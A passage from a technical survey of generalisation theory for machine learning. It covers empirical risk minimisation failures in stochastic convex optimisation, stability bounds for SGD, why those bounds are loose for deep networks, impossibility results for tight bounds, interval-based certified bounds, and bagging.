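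To reach an excess risk of ε, some ERMs need on the order of d/ε examples, and uniform convergence to within ε needs on the order of d/ε². With a million weights, G = B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is ten million examples for those ERMs and a hundred million for uniform convergence, ignoring constants, while one-pass SGD needs 100. Daniel Carmon, Roi Livni and Amir Yehudayoff later proved that every ERM has an excess risk of at most order d/n + 1/√n, up to logarithms, so no ERM can do much worse than the ones in Feldman's examples.

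### Learnability and stability

A problem is *learnable* if some algorithm's average excess risk falls to zero as n grows, at a rate that holds for every data distribution. For binary classification, a class is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds, and then every ERM learns it. Stochastic convex optimisation is learnable without uniform convergence, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues looked for a condition for learnability that also covers such problems.

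They proved that a problem with bounded losses is learnable if and only if it has a stable algorithm that nearly minimises the training loss. An algorithm nearly minimises the training loss if, for every distribution, the average gap between its training loss and the lowest possible training loss goes to zero as n grows. It is stable if replacing one training example changes the loss at any test point by an amount that, averaged over the n positions in the training set, also goes to zero. This is weaker than uniform stability, which limits the change for every position.

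Such an algorithm always learns. Its average generalisation gap is at most its stability, and its training loss is close to the minimum, which is no higher than the training loss of w*. Its average excess risk is therefore at most its stability plus the average amount by which its training loss exceeds the minimum.

Conversely, any algorithm that learns can be made stable by running it on only √n of the n examples. It still learns, though more slowly. Replacing any of the unused examples has no effect, so the average change over all positions is at most M/√n.

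It remains to show that the thinned algorithm's training loss is nearly minimal. The original algorithm has to work for every distribution, including the one that gives each of the n training examples equal probability, for which the population risk is the training loss. Given a few examples drawn at random from the training set, it must therefore nearly reach the lowest training loss. Those examples are also a sample from the true distribution, so it nearly reaches the lowest population risk too. The resulting model was not trained on most of the training set, so its training loss and population risk are almost equal. The lowest training loss is therefore close to the lowest population risk, and the thinned algorithm nearly reaches both.

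The thinned algorithm is used only in the proof, since it would train on just 100 of 10,000 examples. The theorem also allows successful algorithms to be unstable. One-pass SGD, for example, can be very unstable on losses with kinks.

### Small steps on losses with kinks

The bounds for SGD on smooth convex losses rely on two runs never moving further apart when they take a step on the same loss. This can fail if the loss has a kink. For example, with the loss |w| and a step size of 0.1, runs at 0.01 and −0.01 both step towards zero and overshoot, to −0.09 and 0.09, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18.

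Raef Bassily and colleagues worked out how much damage this can do in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*. In a shared step the two gradients differ by at most 2G, and convexity ensures that the difference never points in a direction that helps the runs separate. Only the squared length of the overshoot remains:

$$D_{t+1}^2\le D_t^2+4\alpha^2G^2.$$

After T steps the distance from shared steps alone is at most 2αG√T. Including the changed example gives, for full-batch gradient descent and for SGD with randomly drawn examples,

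$$\gamma\le2G^2\alpha\sqrt T+\frac{4G^2\alpha T}{n}.$$

The second term is of the same order as the bound for smooth losses. The first does not shrink with more data. With the usual settings for one-pass SGD, T = n and α = B/(G√n), it equals 2GB, which is the most the loss can vary over the ball. Bassily and colleagues proved lower bounds that match up to constants when d is large enough, so SGD can be roughly this unstable.

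It disappears with many more, much smaller steps. The bound on the training loss depends mainly on the total step length αT, while the squared overshoots add up to a multiple of α²T. Dividing the step size by 100 and taking 100 times as many steps leaves αT unchanged and divides α²T by 100. With T = n² and α = B/(4Gn^1.5), the bounds on stability and training loss together give an average excess risk of at most about 3.5GB/√n, for any d.

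For G = B = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.035 with a hundred million steps of size 0.00000025. The total step length is 25, compared with 100 for one-pass SGD. The extra steps take more computing time, since SGD makes 10,000 passes over the data instead of one, and full-batch gradient descent computes 10^12 gradients. Making this bound of order 1/√n takes at least about n² steps, whatever the step sizes.

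### How gradient descent finds the bad minimiser

An unstable algorithm may still learn well, as one-pass SGD does. Feldman's problem doesn't show that gradient descent fails either, because a run that starts at the origin is already at a good minimum. Feldman asked whether an ordinary algorithm could ever reach the misleading minima.

*The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) showed that full-batch gradient descent can overfit a convex problem. Each step uses every training example, so the weights can contain a record of the whole set after a single step. Some terms of the convex loss write this record into the weights, and another pushes the weights towards a direction that the recorded examples all miss. The candidate directions are not quite perpendicular, so successive steps could interfere with each other. To prevent this, the problem contains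 many copies of Feldman's construction in separate groups of weights, and gradient descent takes one step in each. With n examples and the usual n steps of order 1/√n, the excess risk is at least a constant with probability at least 1/6. The number of weights, d, is on the order of n², so gradient descent needs at least about √d examples. Earlier work had only shown that it needs at least about log d.

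Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, closed the remaining distance. For step sizes of order 1/√T and T up to order n^1.5, the worst-case excess risk is of order

$$\frac dn+\frac1{\sqrt n},$$

the same as for the worst ERM. With 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, it is 0.02 for 100 weights, 0.11 for 1,000 weights, and no better than a constant for 10,000 or more.

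The constants in the proof are tiny, however. For losses with slope 4 on a ball of radius 1, the lower bound on excess risk in Livni's theorem is never more than about 0.000007. One-pass SGD has an upper bound of 4/√n on the same problems, which falls below that value only after about 300 billion examples. The theorem establishes how the worst case scales, but it gives little information about how badly gradient descent does at ordinary sample sizes.

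### When every minimiser fails

Feldman had also left open whether the unique minimiser could be bad when d is only proportional to n. In February 2026, Burla and Livni's *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* constructed such a problem with 6n weights. With probability at least 1/2, the ERM is unique, and both it and every model whose training loss is within order n^(−1.5) of the minimum have an excess risk of at least a constant.

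Adding random noise to Feldman's loss does not favour the bad direction. Noise that is linear in the weights averages out uniformly over the ball, and nobody can choose it in advance to match a direction that depends on the sample. Burla and Livni instead divide the weights into a message part and a code part. Their loss rewards a message part that records which examples were in the training set, but another term penalises that record unless the code part points towards a direction that those examples miss. Minimising the training loss requires both, so the minimiser overfits.

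Regularised ERM still succeeds on this problem because its training loss stays on the order of 1/√n above the minimum. With 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, a model whose training loss is within 0.000001 of the minimum must fail, while some model within 0.01 of it succeeds. Burla and Livni leave open what happens between these values.

The result also shows that gradient descent can train for too long, even with tiny steps. Once αT is much larger than √n, the previous upper bound on its excess risk is dominated by the term αT/n, but the known lower bounds for this effect required an exponentially long run. Burla and Livni proved that the excess risk can be of order

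$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha T}{n^{1.5}}}$$

when αT exceeds √n, up to a constant maximum. For 10,000 examples and a total step length of 1,000, the lower bound is about 0.03 and the upper bound about 0.1, again without constants. At a total step length of about a million, the lower bound reaches its maximum and gradient descent can overfit completely.

SGD has a similar weakness from its second pass onwards. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) shows that the step size of order 1/√n that is optimal for one pass can give a constant excess risk after two. During the first pass, the weights depend only on earlier examples, so a direction that those examples don't cover can still raise the loss on the next one. By the end of the pass, the weights can encode the entire training set, and the second pass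 can move them towards a direction that no training example covers. The paper's construction has about 512 weights per training example.

The stability bound has the same form for both passes, so it cannot explain why the first pass succeeds. The generalisation gap doesn't explain it either, because Vansover-Hager and colleagues proved that one-pass SGD can have a gap of constant size even when its population risk is nearly optimal. In these cases the model has a higher loss on its training examples than on new ones.

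### What carries over to neural networks

These results show that the algorithm can matter more than the class. On Feldman's problem, a bound that holds uniformly over the ball cannot be better than order √(d/n), because it must also hold in the misleading directions. One-pass SGD searches the same ball and has an excess risk of order 1/√n. On smooth losses, an arbitrary ERM can fail, but ordinary gradient descent avoids this failure because it is stable.

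Properties of the final model may not be enough to tell good minimisers from bad ones. One popular explanation for the success of neural networks is that training finds *flat* minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) constructs a smooth convex problem in which a perfectly flat minimum has constant population risk while a sharp one generalises optimally. Training methods designed to find flat minima can also do worse on such problems than plain gradient descent. Flatness could still help in real networks, but it can't guarantee good generalisation on its own.

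The proofs of the positive results rely on convexity, so the results do not transfer directly to neural networks. In the proof for one-pass SGD, convexity guarantees that a step against the gradient moves the weights towards w* on average, apart from the overshoot. On a non-convex loss the same step can lead away from w*, and the penalised objective can have several minima.

The failures do not transfer directly to deep learning either. They are worst cases, with losses designed to record the training set and then exploit the record, and Burla and Livni stress that their theorem shows only that one bad problem exists. Even in convex learning, some problems avoid these failures. For linear predictors with bounded weights and features and a convex Lipschitz loss, uniform convergence holds in any dimension, so every ERM works. Vansover-Hager and colleagues list as an open question whether a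 second pass of SGD can do similar harm in this setting.

Wilson cites experiments in which networks with randomly drawn weights and a low training loss generalised well. Low training loss alone cannot explain this, because in Burla and Livni's convex problem every model with a low enough training loss generalises badly. The explanation must involve the networks or the data.

For classification, an explanation of generalisation has to take the data into account, as the random-label experiments showed. One-pass SGD succeeds on every distribution in stochastic convex optimisation, but when a class of classifiers has a VC dimension far larger than the number of examples, every algorithm fails on some labellings, even if the labels contain no errors.

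## Why stability bounds are loose for deep networks

The SGD bounds don't explicitly depend on the number of parameters, but they are vacuous for large networks trained in the ordinary way. This is partly because uniform stability must hold for every possible training set, including sets with meaningless labels. The constants G and β are also large for deep networks.

### The same γ for true and random labels

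When Zhang and colleagues trained their small Inception network on random CIFAR-10 labels, the generalisation gap was 0.9. γ bounds the average gap for every data distribution, so it must be at least 0.9.

γ is defined as the worst case over all training sets, so it is the same when the labels are correct. The measured gap on correct labels was 0.14, but the stability bound is still at least 0.9. The sharper bounds for single training sets don't help, because they also contain γ.

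A single wrong label can make γ large. Suppose we replace one example in a correctly labelled training set with an easily recognised picture of a cat, labelled "ship". Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted every label even when only some were random, so a network trained on the altered set predicts "ship" for this picture. A network trained on the original set almost certainly predicts "cat". If the test point is this picture with the label "ship", the loss is 0 for the first network and 1 for the second, so γ is close to 1.

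Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker define a weaker notion, *data-dependent uniform stability*, which averages over training sets from the true distribution but still takes the worst replacement and the worst test point. It is also close to 1 in this example, because the mislabelled cat can be both the replacement and the test point. A useful notion has to average over the replacement too.

Replacing the error rate with a margin loss doesn't obviously help. It would help if the networks fitted random labels only with small margins, because the training loss on those labels would then be high. But in Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's AlexNet experiment, the raw margins for true and random labels looked alike.

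Early stopping partly avoids this problem. If training ends after a fixed number of steps, enough to learn the true labels but too few to memorise random ones, the figure of 0.9 no longer follows. The range of suitable stopping times is narrow, because random labels took only a small constant factor longer to fit. The mislabelled cat also remains a problem if the network has learnt its label before training stops.

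On-average stability avoids these objections because it equals the average generalisation gap on the actual distribution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but add that researchers have found on-average stability difficult to use. Zhao describes much of the modern theory as a move from worst-case stability to weaker or data-dependent notions.

### Which conditions of the SGD theorems fail

The non-convex SGD theorem still holds, so a run that memorises random labels must either break one of the theorem's conditions or have constants that make the bound at least 0.9. Ordinary training breaks several conditions. The theorem assumes step sizes that shrink like c/t, but people usually keep the step size constant for long stretches. It assumes a finite β, but a ReLU network has kinks. It assumes a loss between 0 and 1, but the logarithmic loss commonly used for training has no upper limit.

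Zhang and colleagues also call the non-convex analysis pessimistic because it allows only very few passes over the data, and they conclude from their experiments that training over many passes is not uniformly stable. Two of them, Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, co-wrote the SGD theorems.

### How depth, width and weight size enter the constants

A network that multiplies its input, 1, by L weights in turn shows how depth and weight size affect G and β. If each weight equals s, the slope of the output with respect to any one weight is the product of the others, s^(L−1), so the gradient has length √L·s^(L−1). The second derivative with respect to two different weights is s^(L−2), so the largest curvature is (L − 1)s^(L−2).

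With ten layers and s = 1, the gradient has length 3.2 and the largest curvature is 9. With s = 2, they are 1,619 and 2,304. The stability bounds for convex losses contain G², which is 262,144 times as large at s = 2 as at s = 1. If nothing limits the weights, this chain has no finite G or β.

The bound depends on the network's width through G, even though the number of parameters does not appear in the formula. The gradient of the output with respect to the last layer's weights is the vector of activations from the last hidden layer. If each of the m units in that layer has an activation of about 1, this vector has a norm of about √m, so G² grows in proportion to m. A layer of a thousand units therefore multiplies the bound by about a thousand.

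Designers can remove this factor by dividing each layer's signals by √m, as Cayci (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, does. Cayci computes both constants for such networks with smooth activation functions. If the activation's values and slopes never exceed 1, the gradient of the output has length at most

$$1+\frac{\zeta}{\sqrt m}\,\sqrt L\,\kappa^{L-1}.$$

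Here ζ limits the length of the output layer's weight vector, and κ is the largest factor by which any weight matrix can stretch a signal, divided by √m. For a fixed ζ, the bound on the curvature is proportional to

$$\frac{L\kappa^{L-1}}{\sqrt m}+\left(\frac{L\kappa^{L-1}}{\sqrt m}\right)^2.$$

In these formulas, extra width shrinks the constants, but depth still enters as an exponent. Weights drawn from a standard normal distribution give κ of about 2, so with ten layers Lκ^(L−1) is about 5,120. For a width of 1,000, the first term of the curvature formula is 162 and the second is about 26,000. The width would have to reach 26 million before both terms fell to 1. Both bounds hold only while the weights stay in a limited region, because κ and ζ grow with the size of that region.

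Besides large constants, stability bounds can be loose because the distance between two weight vectors can greatly overstate the difference between two networks. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes no prediction. Two runs could therefore end with very different weights and still compute the same function. El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, describe the reliance on weight distance as one of the main weaknesses of earlier SGD analyses. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) compares predictions instead of weights.

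### Practical step sizes and training lengths

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured the constants on a small network trained on MNIST, with three convolutional layers, a final layer of 16 units and about 18,000 parameters. The largest gradient they saw had length 78.72, and the largest curvature was 1,692. They measured these only along the training path, so the true G and β are at least this large.

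The table puts these values into the non-convex formula of Hardt and colleagues, for 60,000 training examples and steps of size c/t.

| c | Bound on γ after one pass | Bound on γ after ten passes | Passes until the bound reaches 1 | Total step length over ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 72 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 9.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Only the first row allows several passes over the training data, and its 600,000 steps add up to a shorter total length than two steps of constant size 0.01.

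The bound for shared steps is even looser when the step size α is constant. The sharpest curvature of a network in training tends to hover just above 2/α, so the largest expansion in a shared step, 1 + αβ, is about 3. After 20 steps, the proof allows a difference between two runs to grow by a factor of 3.5 billion, whereas the runs in Hardt and colleagues' experiments separated more slowly than linearly.

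### Stability on the actual data distribution

Kuzborskij and Lampert replaced uniform stability with a form of on-average stability that depends on the data distribution and on the starting weights w₁. They analyse SGD that shuffles the examples and makes at most one pass over them, so the number of steps T is at most the number of examples n.

For convex losses with steps of c/√t, they bound the average gap by a quantity of order

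$$\frac{\sqrt{c\,(R(w_1)-R^*)}\;T^{1/4}}{n}+\frac{c\,\sigma\sqrt T}{n},$$

where R* is the lowest possible population risk and σ² limits the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. The worst-case bound for these steps is of order √T/n. With c = 1, one pass over 10,000 examples and a start whose risk is 0.01 above the minimum, the first term is 0.0001, while the worst-case bound is 0.01, ignoring constants. If σ is 1, though, the second term is also 0.01 and the advantage disappears.

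For non-convex losses between 0 and 1, with steps of c/t, their bound is

$$\frac{1+\frac1{cb}}{n}\,\big(2cG^2\big)^{\frac1{1+cb}}\,\big(E[R(A(S))]\;T\big)^{\frac{cb}{1+cb}}.$$

It resembles the 2016 bound with two changes. The number of steps now comes multiplied by the expected population risk of the final model, and b replaces β. Up to constants and logarithms, b is the smaller of β and

$$E\,\|\nabla^2\ell(w_1,z)\|+\rho\Big(c\sigma+\sqrt{c\,(R(w_1)-R^*)}\Big).$$

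The first term is the average curvature at the starting point, and ρ is the largest rate at which the curvature can change as the weights move. If training starts in a flat region with low risk, b can therefore be much smaller than the worst-case β.

If the training loss falls fast enough, a corollary improves the rate after one full pass from n^(−1/(1+cb)) to 1/n. With cb = 1 and 50,000 examples, and again ignoring constants, the rate drops from 0.0045 to 0.00002.

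The theory also supports choosing among pretrained starting points. Someone with K candidate networks can compute the training loss of each one before training and, for convex losses, start from the one with the lowest. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit the error of this selection. The non-convex version also accounts for the curvature at each candidate, which takes much less computation to estimate than calculating every second derivative.

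On the MNIST network, the new bound was about ten times smaller than the 2016 one. Starting from partly trained weights reduced it further, which Kuzborskij and Lampert attribute to the lower risk at those starting points.

That comparison used c = 0.001, which is larger than the theorem allows. The theorem requires c to be at most 1/β, which is 0.0006 with the measured curvature, and at most 1/(4(2β ln T)²), which is below a billionth for any run of more than 110 steps. With c that small, the weights would move by less than a millionth in a whole pass. The tenfold gain therefore comes from applying the formula where the theorem does not guarantee it.

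Computing the bound also requires G, β and ρ for all the weights, the gradient variance, and the population risk of the final model, which is what a user wants to bound. Kuzborskij and Lampert estimated this risk on validation data, but someone with validation data can measure the generalisation gap directly. Their alternative is to use the risk at the starting point, assuming that training does not raise it. For a randomly initialised ten-class network, that risk is near 0.9, so the factor it contributes is close to 1.

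The bound also doesn't separate true labels from random ones very well. If cb is 1 and nothing else changes, lowering the final risk from 0.90 to 0.14 makes the bound 2.5 times smaller, while the actual gap becomes more than six times smaller. This comparison is hypothetical, since memorising random labels takes many passes over the data and the theorem covers only one.

### Results for particular networks

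Researchers have tried to tighten these bounds by assuming more about the network. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* assumes that the network is *homogeneous* of degree H, so multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^H. A ReLU network without bias terms has this property, with H equal to its depth. If some layers are normalised, meaning that each uses only the direction of its weights, H is the number of remaining layers.

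For two classes, the sign of the output determines the predicted class, so the analysis follows only the direction of the weight vector, w/‖w‖. An ordinary step of size α moves this direction like a step of size α‖w‖^(H−2). The loss in the main theorem is zero for a correct answer and otherwise equals the size of the output, and training on it shrinks the weights over time. With H = 3, steps of order 1/√t therefore move the direction only like steps of order 1/t, to which the older stability argument applies. With H = 4, the same formula allows ordinary steps of constant order.

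Step sizes of 1/√t allow much more training than step sizes of 1/t. Over 500,000 updates, they add up to about 1,414, compared with 13.7 for 1/t. In an experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the slower decay trained faster and gave better test accuracy. The resulting bound on the average gap is of order T^a/n with a < 1, so training can make several passes over the data before the bound becomes vacuous.

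The theorem requires noisy labels and a training loss that stays above half the lowest achievable population loss, with both losses measured after scaling the weight vector to length 1. Some condition like this is unavoidable, because a network that fits noise has a generalisation gap that more data cannot remove. The condition excludes networks that fit every noisy label, including those in the random-label experiments. The bound does not depend on the size of the weights, but it still depends on G and a relaxed form of β, both defined on the unit sphere. Width does not appear explicitly, though it can affect both constants.

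El Harzli and colleagues study an algorithm that returns the ReLU network with the smallest total squared weight among those that output exactly the correct label, +1 or −1, on every training example. This idealises very long training, so the number of steps does not matter. They also need no limit on G or β, and they measure the change in the network's output at a fresh input instead of the distance between weights. Their notion of stability allows large changes with small probability.

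They assume that some network of the same width, whose weight matrices all have Frobenius norm at most B, fits the data however large the training set grows. This excludes data that need ever larger weights, as random labels would. They also assume that the first layers are already stable, with an output that changes by at most ε, and that the next layer's weight matrix has a rank of almost one. Under these assumptions, one replaced example changes the whole network's output by at most

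$$C\left(1+B^{2L-k+1}+a\,B^{3L-k+1}\right)\varepsilon,$$

where L is the depth, k is the position of the nearly rank-one layer, a measures how far that layer is from rank one, and C is a constant.

The low rank matters because a rank-one layer passes on only a single number, s. The rest of a ReLU network without bias terms can only multiply s by one constant if it is positive and by another if it is negative. The outputs of +1 and −1 on the training examples determine these constants, so two networks with nearly the same first layers must have nearly the same outputs. El Harzli and colleagues also construct a network with stable first layers but no low-rank layer after them, in which replacing one training example changes the output by a constant amount.

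The width does not appear in this bound, but the weight norms again do, with the depth in the exponent. For B = 2, ten layers, k = 2 and an exactly rank-one layer, the factor in front of ε is about 524,000. If ε shrinks like 1/√n, reducing the product of this factor and ε to 0.1 takes about 27 trillion examples, ignoring C. The theorem shows how stability can pass from early layers to later ones, but it assumes that the early layers are stable.

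Cayci's result covers *stochastic Gauss–Newton*, a training method that rescales each gradient using a matrix built from the slopes of the network's outputs. Directions in which the outputs are already sensitive get shorter steps. Cayci keeps the weights in a limited region around their starting values and assumes that the output slopes for different training examples stay clearly independent of each other. With a further condition on how this information accumulates during training, the method has, after k steps, uniform stability of order

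$$\frac kn+\frac{\sqrt k}{m^{1/4}}.$$

Width helps here because a wider network behaves more like a linear model near its starting weights. But after 1,000 steps, reducing the second term to 0.1 requires a width of ten billion, ignoring constants. The independence assumption is standard for widths of order n² log n, which for 10,000 examples is about a billion units per layer. The first term also reaches 1 when the number of steps equals the number of examples. The hidden constants still depend on depth, which appears as the exponent of κ.

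Damping, a constant added to the method's rescaling matrix, makes training more stable, but a fixed amount also leaves some training error that more steps do not remove.

### When no bound can be tight

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) showed that these bounds are loose for reasons beyond crude proofs. In the paper, a bound is *tight* if it is close to the true population risk, and *uniformly tight* if this holds for all algorithms and all distributions. For data that some model in the class labels perfectly, a uniformly tight bound exists exactly when there is a good *estimator*, a rule that estimates the population risk from the training set and the trained model.

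Suppose the population is 100,000 images, the model class can label them in every possible way, and 50,000 random draws from these images form the training set. The trained model h fits the training set perfectly. If the algorithm ignored the data and always returns h, which happens to be the true labelling, the population risk is 0. If the algorithm instead picked h at random from all the labellings that fit, h is wrong on about half of the images missing from the training set. At least 50,000 images are missing, so the population risk is at least about 1/4.

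An estimator that uses only h and the training set must return the same value in both cases, so its error is at least 1/8 in one of them. In general, for a class of VC dimension v, the error is about (v − n)/(4v), which approaches 1/4 when v is much larger than n. This can happen for networks with millions of weights. Gastpar and colleagues prove that every estimator errs this much for a large share of combinations of algorithm and distribution.

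The theorem doesn't contradict the held-out-test bound, because a held-out test uses data that the estimator doesn't take as input. Gastpar and colleagues place most VC, norm, margin and flatness bounds within the theorem's scope, but say other researchers may reasonably disagree. Someone could also argue that uniform tightness is unnecessary, because people can check whether a bound is tight for the network they trained.

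Stability bounds use knowledge of the algorithm, so this theorem does not cover them. For example, an algorithm that always returns the same model is easy to evaluate because Hoeffding's inequality applies to its training error. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns certain kinds of distribution well, no estimator can be accurate for it on all distributions, even with a complete description of the algorithm.

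Their main example uses *parity functions*, which output whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of bits is odd. Suppose the strings have 100 bits, the training set has 20 random examples, and the algorithm chooses a function that uses only the first 20 positions whenever one fits. About 29% of the time, exactly one such function fits the examples, whatever their labels are. If the true function also uses only the first 20 positions, the algorithm has found it and its risk is 0. Otherwise its risk is 1/2, because two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. The training set can't be used to tell which case holds.

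For deterministic algorithms of this kind and at least six examples, Gastpar and colleagues show that no estimator of the true risk can guarantee an error below 0.25 with probability 68%. With eleven classes instead of two, an estimator comes within 0.45 of the true risk at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip between the two possible risks.

Image classification is very different from parity. Gastpar and colleagues reply that ordinary networks can represent parities, and that SGD provably learns some parities with specially designed architectures. This makes the theorem relevant to some networks, but it doesn't show that every bound must fail for typical image classifiers.

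### What extra knowledge makes a tight bound possible

Gastpar, Nachum, Shafer and Weinberger suggest that a bound for overparameterised models should either name the distributions for which it is tight or assume a property of the algorithm that prevents it from learning the problematic kinds of distribution. In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), they asked which algorithms have bounds that are tight on average over a given family of distributions.

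Suppose we draw a distribution at random from the family, then draw the training set from it. The training set doesn't reveal exactly which distribution produced it, so the population risk of the trained model remains uncertain. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) shows that a tight bound exists if and only if the variance of the population risk, given the training set, is small. One direction follows because the guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean, and that error is the variance. In the parity example the risk is 0 or 1/2, and if both are equally likely given the data, the variance is 1/16 and the best guess is always wrong by 1/4.

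If an algorithm learns the whole family well, tight bounds are possible for every other algorithm, because one can train the good learner on the same data and measure how often the other model disagrees with it. The reverse does not hold, because an algorithm that always returns the same model has a tight bound but learns nothing.

The 2025 paper also connects stability to whether a tight bound exists. If an algorithm picks a function from a collection of about 2^n nearly uncorrelated functions whenever one of them fits the training data, it has no tight bound. For some family of distributions, every estimator is then wrong by nearly 1/4 at least 16% of the time. Such an algorithm can be unstable, because replacing one training example can switch it to an unrelated function. Conversely, Gastpar and colleagues prove that a tight bound exists if removing several training examples hardly changes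 the algorithm's loss on the distributions in the family.

Another of their lower bounds applies to any class whose VC dimension v is large enough, but only if the number of examples n is at most √v/10. For a VC dimension of 100 million, that limit is 1,000 examples, far fewer than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. They list the case where n is between √v and v as an open question.

The positive result requires much less than uniform stability. Adding a mislabelled cat picture to the training set changes the prediction for that picture but hardly affects the error rate on ordinary pictures. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiments, test error fell roughly like n^(−0.43). At that rate, removing a tenth of the training set would raise the error by only about 5% in relative terms. Networks with a γ close to 1 may therefore still be stable enough in this sense to have tight bounds on natural data.

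*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* gives a data-dependent bound of this kind. The *Gibbs algorithm* is the randomised algorithm with a KL penalty from the discussion of the average gap, and the penalty strength λ acts as a temperature. The algorithm's uniform stability bound, 2M²/(λn), becomes vacuous for an error rate when λ falls to 2/n, and at low temperatures the algorithm can fit random labels too. The paper instead uses the training errors at higher temperatures, which indicate whether the model will generalise at low ones. On correctly labelled MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the computed bounds are close to the test error.

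## Bounds that can be computed for real networks

The constant γ is a maximum over all possible training sets, and it is close to 1 for a network that can memorise labels. But a user has only one training set, and a computer can prove how stable training is near that set. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker turn such proofs into a bound on the average gap.

### Following every training run at once

Abstract Gradient Training, which Philip Sosnin and colleagues developed partly to study deliberately corrupted training data, follows training step by step but stores an interval for each weight instead of a single number. After each step, the intervals contain every value the weights could have reached if someone had replaced up to k of the n training examples with anything.

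Ordinary arithmetic on the intervals gives a range for each value the network computes. If a weight lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and its input between 1 and 1.2, their product lies between 1.9 and 2.52. Repeating this for every sum and product gives a lower and an upper limit on the loss at a test point, and these limits hold for every network that training could have returned. Replacing k examples can therefore change the loss there by at most the difference between the two limits. The proof doesn't need a convex loss, a known G or β, or small steps.

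The intervals are wider than necessary because they don't record how the weights depend on each other. Suppose two weights each lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and always add up to 1. The intervals alone allow any sum from 0.8 to 1.2. This slack builds up with every layer and training step.

### From one training set to the distribution

Let ε(S) be the most that the loss at any test point can change when someone replaces one example in the training set S. The average generalisation gap is at most the average of ε(S) over training sets drawn from the data distribution. But users can bound ε only near the training set they have, and training on another draw might be much less stable.

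Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker solve this with a smoothed version of ε, an idea from differential privacy:

$$B(S)=\max_{S'}\ \varepsilon(S')\,e^{-\tau\,d(S,S')}.$$

Here d(S, S′) is the number of examples in which the two training sets differ, and τ is a positive rate that the user chooses in advance. B(S) takes the instability of every other training set into account but discounts it by distance. Replacing one example of S changes each distance by at most 1, so it changes ln B by at most τ. McDiarmid's inequality therefore applies to ln B and shows that the observed value is rarely far below its average. Hoeffding's lemma then supplies the step from the average of ln B to the average of B. With probability at least 1 − δ,

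$$\text{average gap}\le B(S)\,\exp\left(\tau\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}+\frac{n\tau^2}{8}\right).$$

With the default τ = 1/√n, the exponential factor is about 3.9 at δ = 0.05 for every n. For 500 examples, the discount factor is 0.37 for a training set that differs in 22 examples and 0.01 for one that differs in 100, so distant training sets matter little even if the algorithm is much less stable on them.

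Computing B requires loss ranges for many values of k, but not a separate run for each, because intervals that allow for 50 replacements also cover every smaller number. M is the loss range from one further run that allows all n examples to change. If that range is infinite, the bound is vacuous. Limiting the length of each gradient narrows the intervals, and the computed bounds fell as Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tightened this limit.

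The worst test point can lie far from any real data, as it did in their experiment with points in the plane. They therefore also compute a version that averages the loss range over a separate validation set, with a correction for the set's finite size.

### Tests of the certified bounds

The tests covered four kinds of data. The simplest was half-moons, two interleaved crescents of points, with up to 3,200 training examples in the main comparisons. The other tests used 500 training examples each. On MNIST, a small network learned to tell odd digits from even ones. On ImageNet, a classification head, which is a small network on top of a larger one with fixed weights, learned to tell five kinds of animal from five kinds of object. In the language-model tests, heads with 16 hidden units learned to detect hate speech in tweets from the outputs of Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The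 guarantee covers the training of the head and treats the language model as fixed.

The certified bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than those from the SGD formula of Hardt and colleagues with rigorous constants. They were about as tight as bounds with estimated constants, which are not guaranteed to hold. The estimated bound of Kuzborskij and Lampert, for example, repeatedly fell below the true generalisation gap. For a model trained on 500 examples over 100 steps, computing the certificates for 100 values of k took two to four seconds.

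The bounds grew looser with more hidden layers, and Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker warn that long training can also make them vacuous. A change that improves the bound may only have tightened the intervals, without improving generalisation.

The theorem also bounds only the average gap. An appendix sketches a version of Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 bound that applies to the gap of the trained network, with the loss range over all reachable models replacing γ. For 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula multiplies that range by 56. With losses between 0 and 1, this bound is vacuous if some change of training data can move the loss at any point by more than about 0.017, and a network that stays within that limit has hardly learned anything.

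### Bagging

*Bagging* makes a training procedure stable by training the same algorithm on many random subsets of the data, called bags, and averaging the predictions. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023) proved in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* that this works for any algorithm whose predictions lie in a bounded range.

Suppose predictions lie between 0 and 1, each bag includes each example independently with probability p, and there are so many bags that the random choice of bags averages out. Deleting example i leaves the average over the bags that don't contain it. The prediction at a given test point therefore changes by

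$$\Delta_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{prediction of a bag},\ \text{bag contains example }i)}{1-p}.$$

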